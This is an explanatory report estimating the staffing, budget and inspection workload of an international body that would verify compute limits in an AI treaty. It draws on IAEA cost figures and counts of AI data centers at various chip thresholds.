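# How many people and how much money would it take to verify an AI treaty?

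## What would the body have to check, and how is its size estimated?

Several research groups have proposed AI treaties, in which states would agree to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Many of the proposals include a verification body, an international organization that would check whether states comply, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The verification body's inspectors would visit data centers, and its analysts would review chip records and satellite images.

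As of December 2026, neither such a treaty nor such a body exists, and none of the diplomatic steps below caps training. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). A few days later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Euronews reported on November 24 that the UN chief had urged countries to establish AI safety safeguards within a year (*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The latest understanding between the United States and China concerns human control of military AI, but neither side has explained how it will work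 (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Some domestic rules, including the EU's AI Act, already use computing thresholds. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them. A treaty between rivals would need an independent check. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) calls verification the major obstacle to an agreement, because a state that cannot check on the others has reason to assume they are cheating and to cheat in turn.

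### Why the proposals limit chips and data centers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust repeatedly until the model performs well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, the most useful text for working out what a treaty would involve. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including the long first run that creates a model and any later run that modifies it. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This is an amount of work, unlike FLOP per second, which measures the speed of the machine doing it.

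Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, though, and they want to stop dangerous systems before they exist, so the amount of computation serves as a stand-in. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five properties that make computing power a good place to intervene:

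- Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of it.
- It sits in large clusters and data centers, which are easier to observe than data or algorithms.
- Chips are physical objects, so a state can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.
- Inspectors can measure it.
- Very few companies control it. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets two thresholds for training runs. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) are illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took roughly four times that much computation to train.

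To enforce a limit on operations, the body has to know who owns enough chips to exceed it. Chips differ in speed, so the draft measures them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Any group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the state has declared.

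The figure of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate at 8-bit precision, which doubles their speed, and that they reach half their peak in practice. These assumptions cancel out, so 16 chips perform 16 × 989 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days and a run of 10²⁴ takes two years. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore reach the monitored band fairly easily, but reaching the prohibited band would be impractical.

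The level of the limit greatly affects how much there is to inspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would forbid training above a set size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If the arithmetic above is extended (neither work does this), a data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the lowest limit in about 12 days but would need about 32 years to break the highest. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor that data center under the lowest limit, but arguably not under the highest, unless its owner could link it to many others.

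The limit might also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the body would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep restricting the same abilities, and there are many more small clusters than large ones. Their draft also restricts research to try to slow these improvements in algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect enforcement to become more expensive as the limit falls, because more actors could break it.

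### The work that needs staff

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) starts from two violations that a verification system must detect: an unauthorized training run and an unauthorized data center. An unauthorized training run can happen inside a building that inspectors know well, but detecting an unauthorized data center requires finding a building that nobody has told them about. Including the upkeep of equipment and the organization itself, there are five kinds of work to staff. The details below come mostly from the draft by Scher and colleagues.

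- Checking declared chips. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Staff compare the register with what is in the racks. They also approve transfers of chips, which states must announce 14 days ahead, and certify the destruction of broken ones. New chips need following from the factory to the data center.
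- Checking what the chips are used for. A chip can be in the right rack and still be part of a prohibited run. For runs in the monitored band, inspectors at the facility would review the training code and give written approval before the run starts. Staff can also measure power draw and network traffic, or repeat a declared computation to see whether it gives the declared result.
- Looking for undeclared sites. This is mostly desk work with satellite images, electricity data, customs records, financial records and reports from whistleblowers. When the evidence points to a particular place, a challenge inspection follows. The draft gives the state 24 hours to grant access and allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one state's territory.
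- Maintaining equipment. Cameras, seals and power meters can report on a site between visits, but somebody has to install them, repair them and examine them for tampering. The IAEA, which works this way already, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals in place.
- Running the organization. The draft provides for divisions for administration and finance, for legal matters and for technical reviews. Recruitment, training and the protection of confidential data belong here too.

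Two features of the draft make it harder to count the staff needed for verification. First, it restricts some AI research, so the body would also interview researchers and coordinate auditors placed inside high-risk organizations. A treaty that limited only chips and training runs would not need those people. Second, the United States and China would each run a separate verification effort with their own intelligence agencies, and every state would search its own territory for chips. Much of the cost of verification would therefore fall on national budgets, and the body's own budget would be less than the treaty's total cost worldwide.

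Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals give the five tasks unequal attention, focusing more on monitoring chips already under control than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. An estimate based on those proposals is therefore likely to be most reliable for visits to known data centers and least reliable for the search for unknown ones.

### From sites to inspectors to a budget

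A bottom-up estimate builds the cost from tasks, people and equipment. For routine inspections of declared sites the core of it is one multiplication and one division:

inspector-days per year = sites × visits per site per year × inspectors per visit × days per visit

inspectors = inspector-days per year ÷ field days per inspector per year

An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day at a site. Field days are the days per year an inspector can spend at sites once travel, preparation, report writing, training and leave are subtracted.

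Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 300 declared sites and a team of four inspectors visits each one four times a year, for three days per visit. That takes 300 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 14,400 inspector-days a year. If each inspector can work 100 days a year in the field, the body needs 144 inspectors.

Estimating the budget takes three more steps. The first is to add the staff who do not go on routine visits, such as analysts, technicians, lawyers and managers. The second is to multiply the total number of staff by the full cost per person, which covers salary, benefits, travel, training, personal equipment and a share of overhead such as offices and computer systems. The third is to add the cost of monitoring hardware, with its purchase price spread over the years it lasts, plus upkeep. Overhead is easy to count twice, once in the cost per person and again as a separate line.

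The first formula multiplies its factors, so changing any one of them changes the number of inspectors by the same proportion. Monthly visits instead of quarterly ones would triple the number from 144 to 432, while teams of two would halve it from 144 to 72. Errors also multiply, so if all four factors were 50% higher than assumed, the workload would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1) and the body would need about 730 inspectors. A planner could easily be wrong by that much about each factor, because nobody has yet inspected a data center under such a treaty.

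The formula also covers only inspectors who visit a site and leave. Scher and colleagues want continuous verification at declared sites, at first by inspectors with ongoing physical access to the chips, because they do not trust current technology to do the job remotely. Staffing for a permanent presence depends on shifts and posts rather than visits, and it can require far more people per site. The formula also omits the search for undeclared sites. That workload depends on the number of suspicious buildings and incomplete sales records to examine, and a state that declares fewer sites may create more of it. The 144 people in the example are therefore the inspectors for one task under one light regime, and the body's whole staff would be larger.

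The formula also treats all sites alike. A real inspection plan would send bigger teams, more often, to the data centers that could break the limit fastest, so estimating the total requires a separate calculation for each class of site, then adding the results.

### The top-down alternative

The other approach estimates the body's size from what comparable organizations spend, rather than from its tasks. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 international organizations and sorted them into six groups by function. The budgets ranged from about $10 million a year for the UN's climate science panel to about $3 billion for the International Space Station. Curl estimated that an AI organization in the group that enforces standards, which includes the IAEA, would cost roughly $50 million to $500 million a year.

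Curl calls existing budgets "imperfect proxies" and acknowledges that the comparison with the IAEA is limited, because few countries build nuclear weapons while many companies, research groups and governments develop AI models. He suggests that a regulator could narrow the task by dealing only with the 40 or so companies that develop the most capable models, or by regulating hardware. The same range of $50 million to $500 million covers both options, although auditing a few dozen firms is a very different job from accounting for the chips in every large data center.

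The top-down range does not depend on the number of sites, the frequency of visits or the size of a team. Doubling the sites in the example above would raise the bottom-up figure from 144 inspectors to 288 but leave the range unchanged. A government cannot use the range to work out whether cameras would save money or whether a lower training limit would exceed the budget. Curl gives the same range, $50 million to $500 million, for an organization that coordinates policy between governments and inspects nothing, so the range is too coarse to show what inspection costs.

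He was writing about how to fund an AI organization of any kind, not about how large an inspectorate would need to be, and he thought political resistance was a bigger barrier to an enforcement body than money. When he needed a figure that depended on workload, he switched methods and estimated that about 45 companies paying about $200,000 each for audits would bring in roughly $10 million a year.

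The advantage of top-down figures is that they include costs people forget when they list tasks, such as translation, building security and pensions, because existing organizations already pay them. If a bottom-up total for the whole body is well below $50 million, a missing item is the first thing to suspect. A total far above $500 million is harder to dismiss, since a treaty could easily require more inspection than any of the 20 organizations carries out.

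## What do existing inspectorates cost per inspector and per inspection?

Nobody has carried out an inspection under an AI treaty, so an estimate has to use unit costs from other kinds of arms control. Three organizations do comparable work. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the ban on chemical weapons with about 100 staff in the field, and the test ban organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions through a network of 337 facilities. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, gives the OPCW and CTBTO figures but no budget for either organization, so the unit costs below are all for the IAEA. The IAEA does not publish these unit costs, so they are calculated here by dividing its published totals.

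### A year of nuclear inspection

IAEA inspectors made 3,155 visits in 2024, which took 14,777 days in the field, according to the agency's annual report. The IAEA calls these visits verification activities, and they include inspections, checks of a facility's design and access at short notice. That year, 1,388 facilities and other locations were under safeguards, the IAEA's name for its checks on nuclear material. The workload changes little from year to year. The IAEA counted 3,136 visits and 14,302 field days in 2023, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 visits in 191 states for 2025.

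On average, each location gets 2.3 visits a year and each visit takes 4.7 field days, but these figures vary widely. Under the approach in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), inspectors concentrate on places where a state could obtain weapons material quickly, and they visit the rest less often.

The calculations below treat field days as inspector-days, because 4.7 days is a long time for a typical visit and looks more like two people staying for a little over two days each. However, the head of the safeguards department, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, described the 2023 total as "calendar days" that inspectors spent at sites, which could mean that a day with two inspectors present counts once. If so, the true number of inspector-days is higher and each one costs less.

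An AI treaty would need its closest inspections in the United States and China. Both are among the five states that the nuclear treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons, and in those states the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. Its figures come mostly from inspections in states that have already given up nuclear weapons, where access may well be easier to arrange.

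The IAEA's budget also buys only partial assurance. For 2024, the agency reached conclusions about 175 states. It concluded for only 75 of them that all nuclear material, including any the state might have hidden, remained in peaceful use. For another 92, it could vouch only for the material the state had declared.

### Cost per visit and per inspector-day

The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, the same as in 2025. Dividing this by the 2024 workload gives:

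- €171.4 million ÷ 3,155 visits = €54,300 per visit
- €171.4 million ÷ 14,777 inspector-days = €11,600 per inspector-day
- €171.4 million ÷ 1,388 locations = €123,500 per location per year

The IAEA's budget and workload figures come from different years, but both have been so stable that this makes little difference. At the 2025 figure of nearly 3,000 visits, each visit would cost about €57,000.

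These figures cover much more than inspectors' time and travel. The verification budget also pays for laboratories, computer systems, cameras, seals, the department's managers and the people who analyze information from states. It includes €13.5 million for services that the whole agency shares.

The €171.4 million excludes two large costs. The first is a share of the €94.6 million that the IAEA spends on central policy, management and administration. Excluding that spending, verification accounts for half of the agency's program budget, so its proportional share would be about €47.5 million. The second is €51.3 million of verification work listed for 2026 that the regular budget does not fund and that the IAEA hopes to cover with voluntary contributions. About €11 million of this is capital investment. The regular budget provides another €1 million for capital investment in verification,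 on top of the €171.4 million. The table shows how the unit costs rise when these amounts are included.

| Costs included | Total | Per visit | Per inspector-day | Per location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular verification budget | €171.4m | €54,300 | €11,600 | €123,500 |
| Plus a share of central administration | €218.9m | €69,400 | €14,800 | €157,700 |
| Regular verification budget plus unfunded work and €1.0m of regular capital | €223.7m | €70,900 | €15,100 | €161,200 |
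| Regular verification budget plus all of these | €271.2m | €86,000 | €18,400 | €195,400 |

An AI verification body could not split its administrative costs with cancer and farming programs, as the IAEA does, so €11,600 is too low an estimate. About €15,000 to €18,000 per inspector-day is more realistic. The top of that range assumes that the IAEA needs everything on its unfunded list, which a finance ministry might dispute.

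Even €18,400 excludes help given as equipment or expertise instead of money. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, but developing new capabilities depends heavily on voluntary funds and in-kind support. For example, the IAEA uses 411 surveillance cameras that belong to national or regional authorities. A new AI body would have to develop nearly all its methods from scratch and would need funding or in-kind support to do so.

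The IAEA's secretariat proposed that spending keep pace with inflation in 2026 and 2027, but member states froze it in cash terms, which cut €51 million from the proposed budget for the two years. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) reports staff complaints that funding has fallen in real terms. The Director General's chief of cabinet told Di Sario that there were limits to how cheaply inspectors could travel and work. The unit costs above therefore come from an organization that its own managers consider underfunded.

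### How much of an inspector's year goes on visits

The number of inspectors is the least certain of the IAEA figures. An IAEA brochure gives "a core group of over 275 inspectors", while the title of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350. Part of the gap may be staff outside the core group who also go on inspections.

With 275 inspectors, 14,777 field days works out at 54 days each per year. With 350, it is 42.

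That is about half of the 100 field days per inspector assumed in the invented example of 300 data centers, where 14,400 inspector-days required 144 inspectors. At the IAEA's rate, the same visits would need about 270 to 340 inspectors. The gap might be smaller in practice, because data centers are more concentrated than nuclear sites and inspectors could live near the main clusters (the IAEA already has regional safeguards offices in Tokyo and Toronto). But an estimate that assumes 100 field days should come with an explanation of how inspectors would spend about twice as many days in the field as the IAEA's do.

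The regular verification budget is €490,000 to €620,000 per inspector, and the broadest total in the table is €775,000 to €986,000 per inspector. Both amounts are several times an inspector's salary because each inspector depends on many other people.

The number of other staff who work on verification is harder to estimate. The IAEA has 2,562 staff, or seven to nine for every inspector, but many of them work on medicine, agriculture or reactor safety. If staff are spread across programs in the same proportions as the regular budget, about 1,000 work on verification, or nearly 1,300 including a share of central administration. That is three to five people per inspector, counting the inspectors themselves. This figure is rough because verification may spend a larger share of its money on equipment than other programs do, and so employ fewer people per euro.

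The total staff needed for a given workload doesn't depend on whether the IAEA has 275 inspectors or 350. A lower count means more field days per inspector but also more support staff per inspector, and the two effects cancel out. About 1,000 to 1,300 people deliver 14,777 inspector-days a year, or roughly 70 to 90 people per 1,000 inspector-days. The example's 14,400 inspector-days would imply a staff of about 980 to 1,250 rather than 144.

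Average costs are useful for estimating the budget of a whole organization, but they are misleading for small changes in the number of visits. An existing body that adds some visits needs more inspector time and travel, but not another laboratory or legal department. Pay and benefits at the IAEA average €126,500 per staff member, which is €2,400 to €3,000 per field day. The IAEA spends €18.2 million a year on all travel, so travel adds at most €1,200 per field day. An extra inspector-day therefore costs around €4,000, about a third of the lowest average in the table. For the same reason, halving the number of visits would save much less than half the budget.

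### Who does the inspecting

The IAEA is only one model for an inspectorate, and historically not the most common. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 99 treaty provisions for checking compliance, drawn from arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, as the Americans and Soviets did at each other's missile factories. In treaties with many parties, an international institution inspected in 47% of cases, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties.

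*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues at the same event, further broke down the data by number of parties. In two-party treaties, 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%) relied on the parties themselves. In many-party treaties, 53% relied on the parties, 26% on a body created by the treaty, and 21% on an existing outside body.

This affects who pays. If the United States and China made a deal with only each other, they would probably follow the historical pattern of sending their own inspectors and covering most of the cost from their defense or intelligence budgets. A central body becomes more likely as more states join. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that mutual inspection among many states would be too hard to coordinate, and that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political. They recommend a new organization for AI. Chennery and colleagues see that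 as a longer-term goal and would start with governments overseeing AI companies under two-party arrangements.

Institutional inspectorates also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The IAEA has cameras at 231 facilities, and equipment at 167 facilities sends data back without anyone visiting.

There are reasons to be cautious about that ratio. Both analyses came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and they give different totals, 33 and 31, for the agreements that contain the 99 mechanisms. Only about 21 of the mechanisms involved institutions, so a few treaties could shift the result considerably. The ratio is also based on counts of treaty provisions, which don't show how much equipment was installed or whether it saved money. Institutions may use more remote monitoring simply because they have to watch many sites in many countries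 for decades.

The pattern does show that the IAEA's costs reflect its reliance on equipment. Its 14,777 field days are enough partly because cameras and seals keep working between visits. An estimate that uses the IAEA's visit frequency but leaves out the equipment would be too low.

Institutional bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they accounted for only 21% of all mechanisms. A central AI body would probably have to carry out challenge inspections too. It would need to keep staff ready for them, but might rarely use that staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. A standing team that makes two visits a year costs nearly as much as one that makes 20, so the average cost per visit is a poor guide to the budget these inspections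 need.

### Could the body afford AI engineers?

More private employers compete for people who understand how to train advanced AI models than for nuclear and chemical inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. The lowest engineer pay in those ranges is nearly four times the highest inspector pay.

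An inspector's salary of around $100,000, plus benefits, is consistent with the IAEA's accounts. The agency's 2026 budget allots €324.1 million to salaries and benefits, or €126,500 for each of its 2,562 staff, which is about $137,000 at the average exchange rate for 2024. This average covers everyone from clerks to directors. It is slightly too low because the staff count includes some people paid from voluntary contributions, which the €324.1 million leaves out.

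Dividing the IAEA's whole operating budget of €436.1 million by the same number of staff gives a full cost of €170,200, or about $184,000, per staff member. That is €43,700 more than pay alone, or about 35 cents for every euro of pay. The additional amount includes roughly €14,000 for the shared headquarters, €11,000 for contractors, €7,000 each for equipment and travel, and €1,400 for training.

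Most of an AI verification body's work doesn't require frontier AI engineers. Technicians with some data center experience can compare serial numbers with a register, check seals and install power meters. Customs records and satellite images require analysts, whose skills are scarce but whose salaries aren't set by AI companies. Frontier engineers are needed for the tasks that involve judging a computation: reviewing training code before a large run, deciding whether a repeated calculation matches the declared one, and working out how a developer might disguise a prohibited run.

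The number of engineers also depends on what the treaty limits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a chemical inspector checks whether a banned substance is present, whereas an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. That judgment may be needed if the treaty restricts capabilities, but a cap on the size of training runs can mostly be verified by measurement, which takes fewer experts.

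The table shows how higher pay would change the total cost of a hypothetical body with 1,000 staff, 300 of them inspectors. Before any raises, each person costs $184,000, the IAEA's average. Some staff then get higher pay, while other costs per person stay the same.

| Who receives higher pay | Annual pay | Total budget | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $137,000 on average | $184m | none |
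| 50 engineers | $500,000 | $203m | 10% |
| 50 engineers | $3 million | $328m | 78% |
| All 300 inspectors | $500,000 | $293m | 59% |
| All 300 inspectors | $3 million | $1,043m | 466% |

The full cost per engineer rises from $184,000 to about $547,000 at the bottom of the frontier range and just over $3 million at the top. Fifty engineers at $500,000 each are affordable. Paying every inspector like a top researcher would make salaries by far the treaty's largest cost, but there seems to be little reason to pay that much for reading serial numbers.

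Highly paid engineers should probably also stay at headquarters. An engineer who earns $500,000 a year and spends 42 to 54 days of it at sites costs $9,000 to $12,000 in pay alone per day on site. If inspectors could bring back the code and measurements, or review them with the engineer over a secure link, the engineer could work on many more cases. But companies and governments may refuse to let sensitive code leave the building, and then the engineer would have to travel.

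The harder problem may be politics within the organization. An engineer on $500,000 would earn several times as much as the colleagues who manage the inspections. The IAEA's Director General has also capped staff costs at 75% of the budget, and they are already at 74%. Hiring 50 engineers at $500,000, the least expensive case in the table, would raise the share to about 77%. Governments could instead lend experts and keep paying them, much as IAEA members already contribute expertise to safeguards. This would reduce the body's budget but not the total cost of the treaty, and states might object to having a rival's employees read their companies' code.

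Keeping staff is a separate expense from hiring them. The OPCW limits employment to seven years, a rule that Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. With such a limit, at least one-seventh of the inspectors leave every year, so an inspectorate the size of the IAEA's would need 39 to 50 new inspectors annually to stay the same size. In 2024, the IAEA's introductory course for inspectors had 11 participants.

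If new inspectors spent their first year mostly in training, that year would take up 14% of their paid time under a seven-year limit and 5% over a 20-year career. Longer contracts would therefore save money, but inspectors would still need retraining. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An AI inspector who stayed for 20 years might have to learn new procedures ten times or more.

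## How many data centers would fall under inspection?

The number depends mostly on how many chips a site may hold before its owner has to declare it. At a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, around 60 data centers worldwide would qualify. At the threshold of 16 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, probably tens of thousands would.

Early estimates counted large data centers of every kind. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cited figures of 100 to 1,000 worldwide and presumed that far fewer held cutting-edge AI chips. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year, so he concluded that the number of large AI sites could grow a lot before they needed more inspections than nuclear sites do. Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that about 500 data centers exceeded 10 megawatts (MW). Both estimates predate most of the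 large AI data centers now running.

### The sites that researchers have found

The best current data come from Epoch AI, a research group that locates AI data centers using satellite images, building permits and company statements. In late November 2026 it was tracking 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (the power available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling). The dataset began with 13 of the largest US sites, so much of its growth comes from better searching.

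Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. The 99 sites include some still under construction, and a US site generally has to be on track to reach at least 100 MW to be included, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

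The coverage figure gives an estimate of the world's total stock of chips. In early September, the 86 sites then in the dataset held 13.9 million H100-equivalents and 13.3 gigawatts, or about 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data. At that ratio, the 99 sites hold about 16.5 million, which implies a world total of around 36 million, or 21 to 55 million across the confidence interval. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which uses sales figures, put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026.

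The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's data together have 4.85 million, about 13% of the estimated world total. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so agreeing on access procedures with them would settle the terms for most of the world's chips.

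Only 32 countries host data centers suitable for advanced AI development, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The United States, China and the European Union have over half of the most powerful ones. Within the United States, 37 of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in five states, including 15 in Texas, so inspectors could live near many of the sites.

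The biggest gap in the data is on China. Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to New York Times reporting relayed in the newsletter *Weekly*. That is less than 8% of the world total in January. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. China may therefore have fewer very large sites than its importance to a treaty would suggest, but outsiders know less about Chinese sites than about those elsewhere.

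### Site counts at four thresholds

Epoch AI's site-by-site list from June 2026 covers 56 places, of which 42 were due to be operating by July 1. Of those, 27 had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the six largest held nearly half of the group's computing power. All 42 had more than 10,000. (These tallies come from adding up Epoch AI's entries, with the later, lower figure for one Chinese site.)

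Nobody has published a comparable list of smaller sites, so their number has to be extrapolated. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very large clusters and many small ones, and fit it to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Under this distribution, each tenfold reduction in the size threshold multiplies the number of sites above it by the same factor.

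The estimates in the table use a curve of this type, but they are this report's own calculations, not MIRI's or Epoch AI's. They assume that 60 sites worldwide have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. That is about twice the 27 in the June list, because Epoch AI's data cover less than half of the world's computing power but probably miss fewer of the largest sites. If the true number is 90, every count in the table rises by half.

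The world's chip stock limits how many small sites there can be. If the 60 large sites average the same size as the 27 known ones, they hold 18.5 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying the number of sites by six at each tenfold step down in size brings the total to 36 million, which matches the estimate above. Factors of four and eight give 27 and 50 million, both within the range of 21 to 55 million. A factor of ten would require 71 million, which is above that range.

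| Declaration threshold (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Known operating sites, July 2026 (data) | Sites worldwide (extrapolation) | Range with factors of 4 and 8 (extrapolation) | Share of world computing power (extrapolation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 27 | 60 (assumed) | not applicable | 51% |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 42 | 360 | 240–480 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | no count | 2,200 | 960–3,800 | 88% |
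| 16 | 15 kilowatts | no count | 54,000 | 12,000–160,000 | nearly all |

The first 360 sites hold about three-quarters of the computing power. Lowering the threshold from 1,000 to 16 adds more than 50,000 sites but only about 12% of the computing power. For comparison, the IAEA safeguards 1,388 locations, which is between the site counts in the second and third rows.

The estimate in the bottom row is by far the least reliable. It extends a curve based on giant data centers down to clusters that fit in a cupboard, and universities and small companies may not buy chips in the pattern the curve implies. Sales records from chip and server makers would show whether they do, but those records are not public.

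A threshold set in megawatts would also cover different sites from one set in H100-equivalents. Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, has 169 MW of IT power but only about 32,000 H100-equivalents in Globaia's copy of the data, because it is thought to use Nvidia's weaker H20 chip. A CoreWeave site in Dalton, Georgia, reaches the same computing power with 28 MW. A threshold of 100 MW would include Zhangbei and leave out Dalton. Electricity use is easier to observe from outside, but China might object to a rule that makes its sites more likely to be inspected because their chips are inefficient.

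These counts will soon be out of date. The computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months. If every existing site became 2.5 times as large, the number above any threshold in the table would roughly double, even with no new sites. The draft treaty would let its governing council limit chip production, which could slow this growth.

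### One campus or eight buildings?

Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator. It has no fixed limit on the distance between them, but its rule of thumb is less than 10 kilometers. The buildings do not have to be networked together.

Other counts define a site differently. The research firm SemiAnalysis ranks Google's facilities around Omaha as one site, including those across the state line in Council Bluffs, Iowa, according to *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter's guide to the largest AI campuses. Epoch AI lists Omaha and Council Bluffs separately.

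Whether an inspectorate should count campuses or buildings depends on what it is estimating. A campus with one operator needs one access agreement and one trip, so it makes sense to count it once when estimating travel and paperwork. Inspectors' time there depends on the number of buildings. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI estimates about 147 MW of total power per building, which works out at seven or eight buildings.

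Cheating is also easier with several buildings. Baker points out that during an inspection, an operator could move undeclared chips into rooms that inspectors have already checked or will not check. He suggests posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and of the facility. A campus with eight buildings would need either a larger team or cameras and seals on the buildings that no inspector is watching.

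The opposite problem arises when several companies share a building. Elon Musk's AI company has 11,000 H100s and about 1,450 older chips in part of a data center in Atlanta, and other tenants use the rest. The treaty would have to specify whether the landlord declares the whole building or each tenant declares its own chips. If each tenant counts as a separate site, the number of sites goes up, but inspectors could still check them all in one visit.

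### The case for a cap of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their cap applies to any "covered chip cluster." Chips count toward the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are used together on a task. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, are enough to form a covered cluster.

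A small company that bought a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would be over the cap. In Globaia's figures, 12,750 B300s equal 32,239 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each, so eight come to about 20.

That is the main reason to think the cap is too low. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for training a new model, so a laboratory with one or two servers is unlikely to build a prohibited model from scratch. But the draft has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, and 16 H100s could reach that in about 73 days. Another objection is that the rule would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

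They chose 16 anyway because few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists, and because a lower cap would be even harder to enforce. In reply to the objection about small laboratories, they argue that the cap has to be low enough to make it difficult to spread a training run over many sites, each too small to declare.

The lower the cap, the more undeclared sites a developer needs for a training run. Suppose a developer wants to finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 30 days, and chips at different sites can work together without any loss of speed. With a cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents, one undeclared site is enough and would finish the run in 12 days. With a cap of 100, the developer needs four sites, and with a cap of 16, it needs 25.

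In practice, chips in different places lose time exchanging data. If that halves their speed, the developer needs 49 sites instead of 25. AI companies already train models across several buildings and campuses, but they can use fast dedicated connections. Under the draft, sites connected that way would count as a single covered cluster. Training across hidden sites with slower connections would be harder. The draft also bans research into decentralized training methods that would help people avoid monitored facilities.

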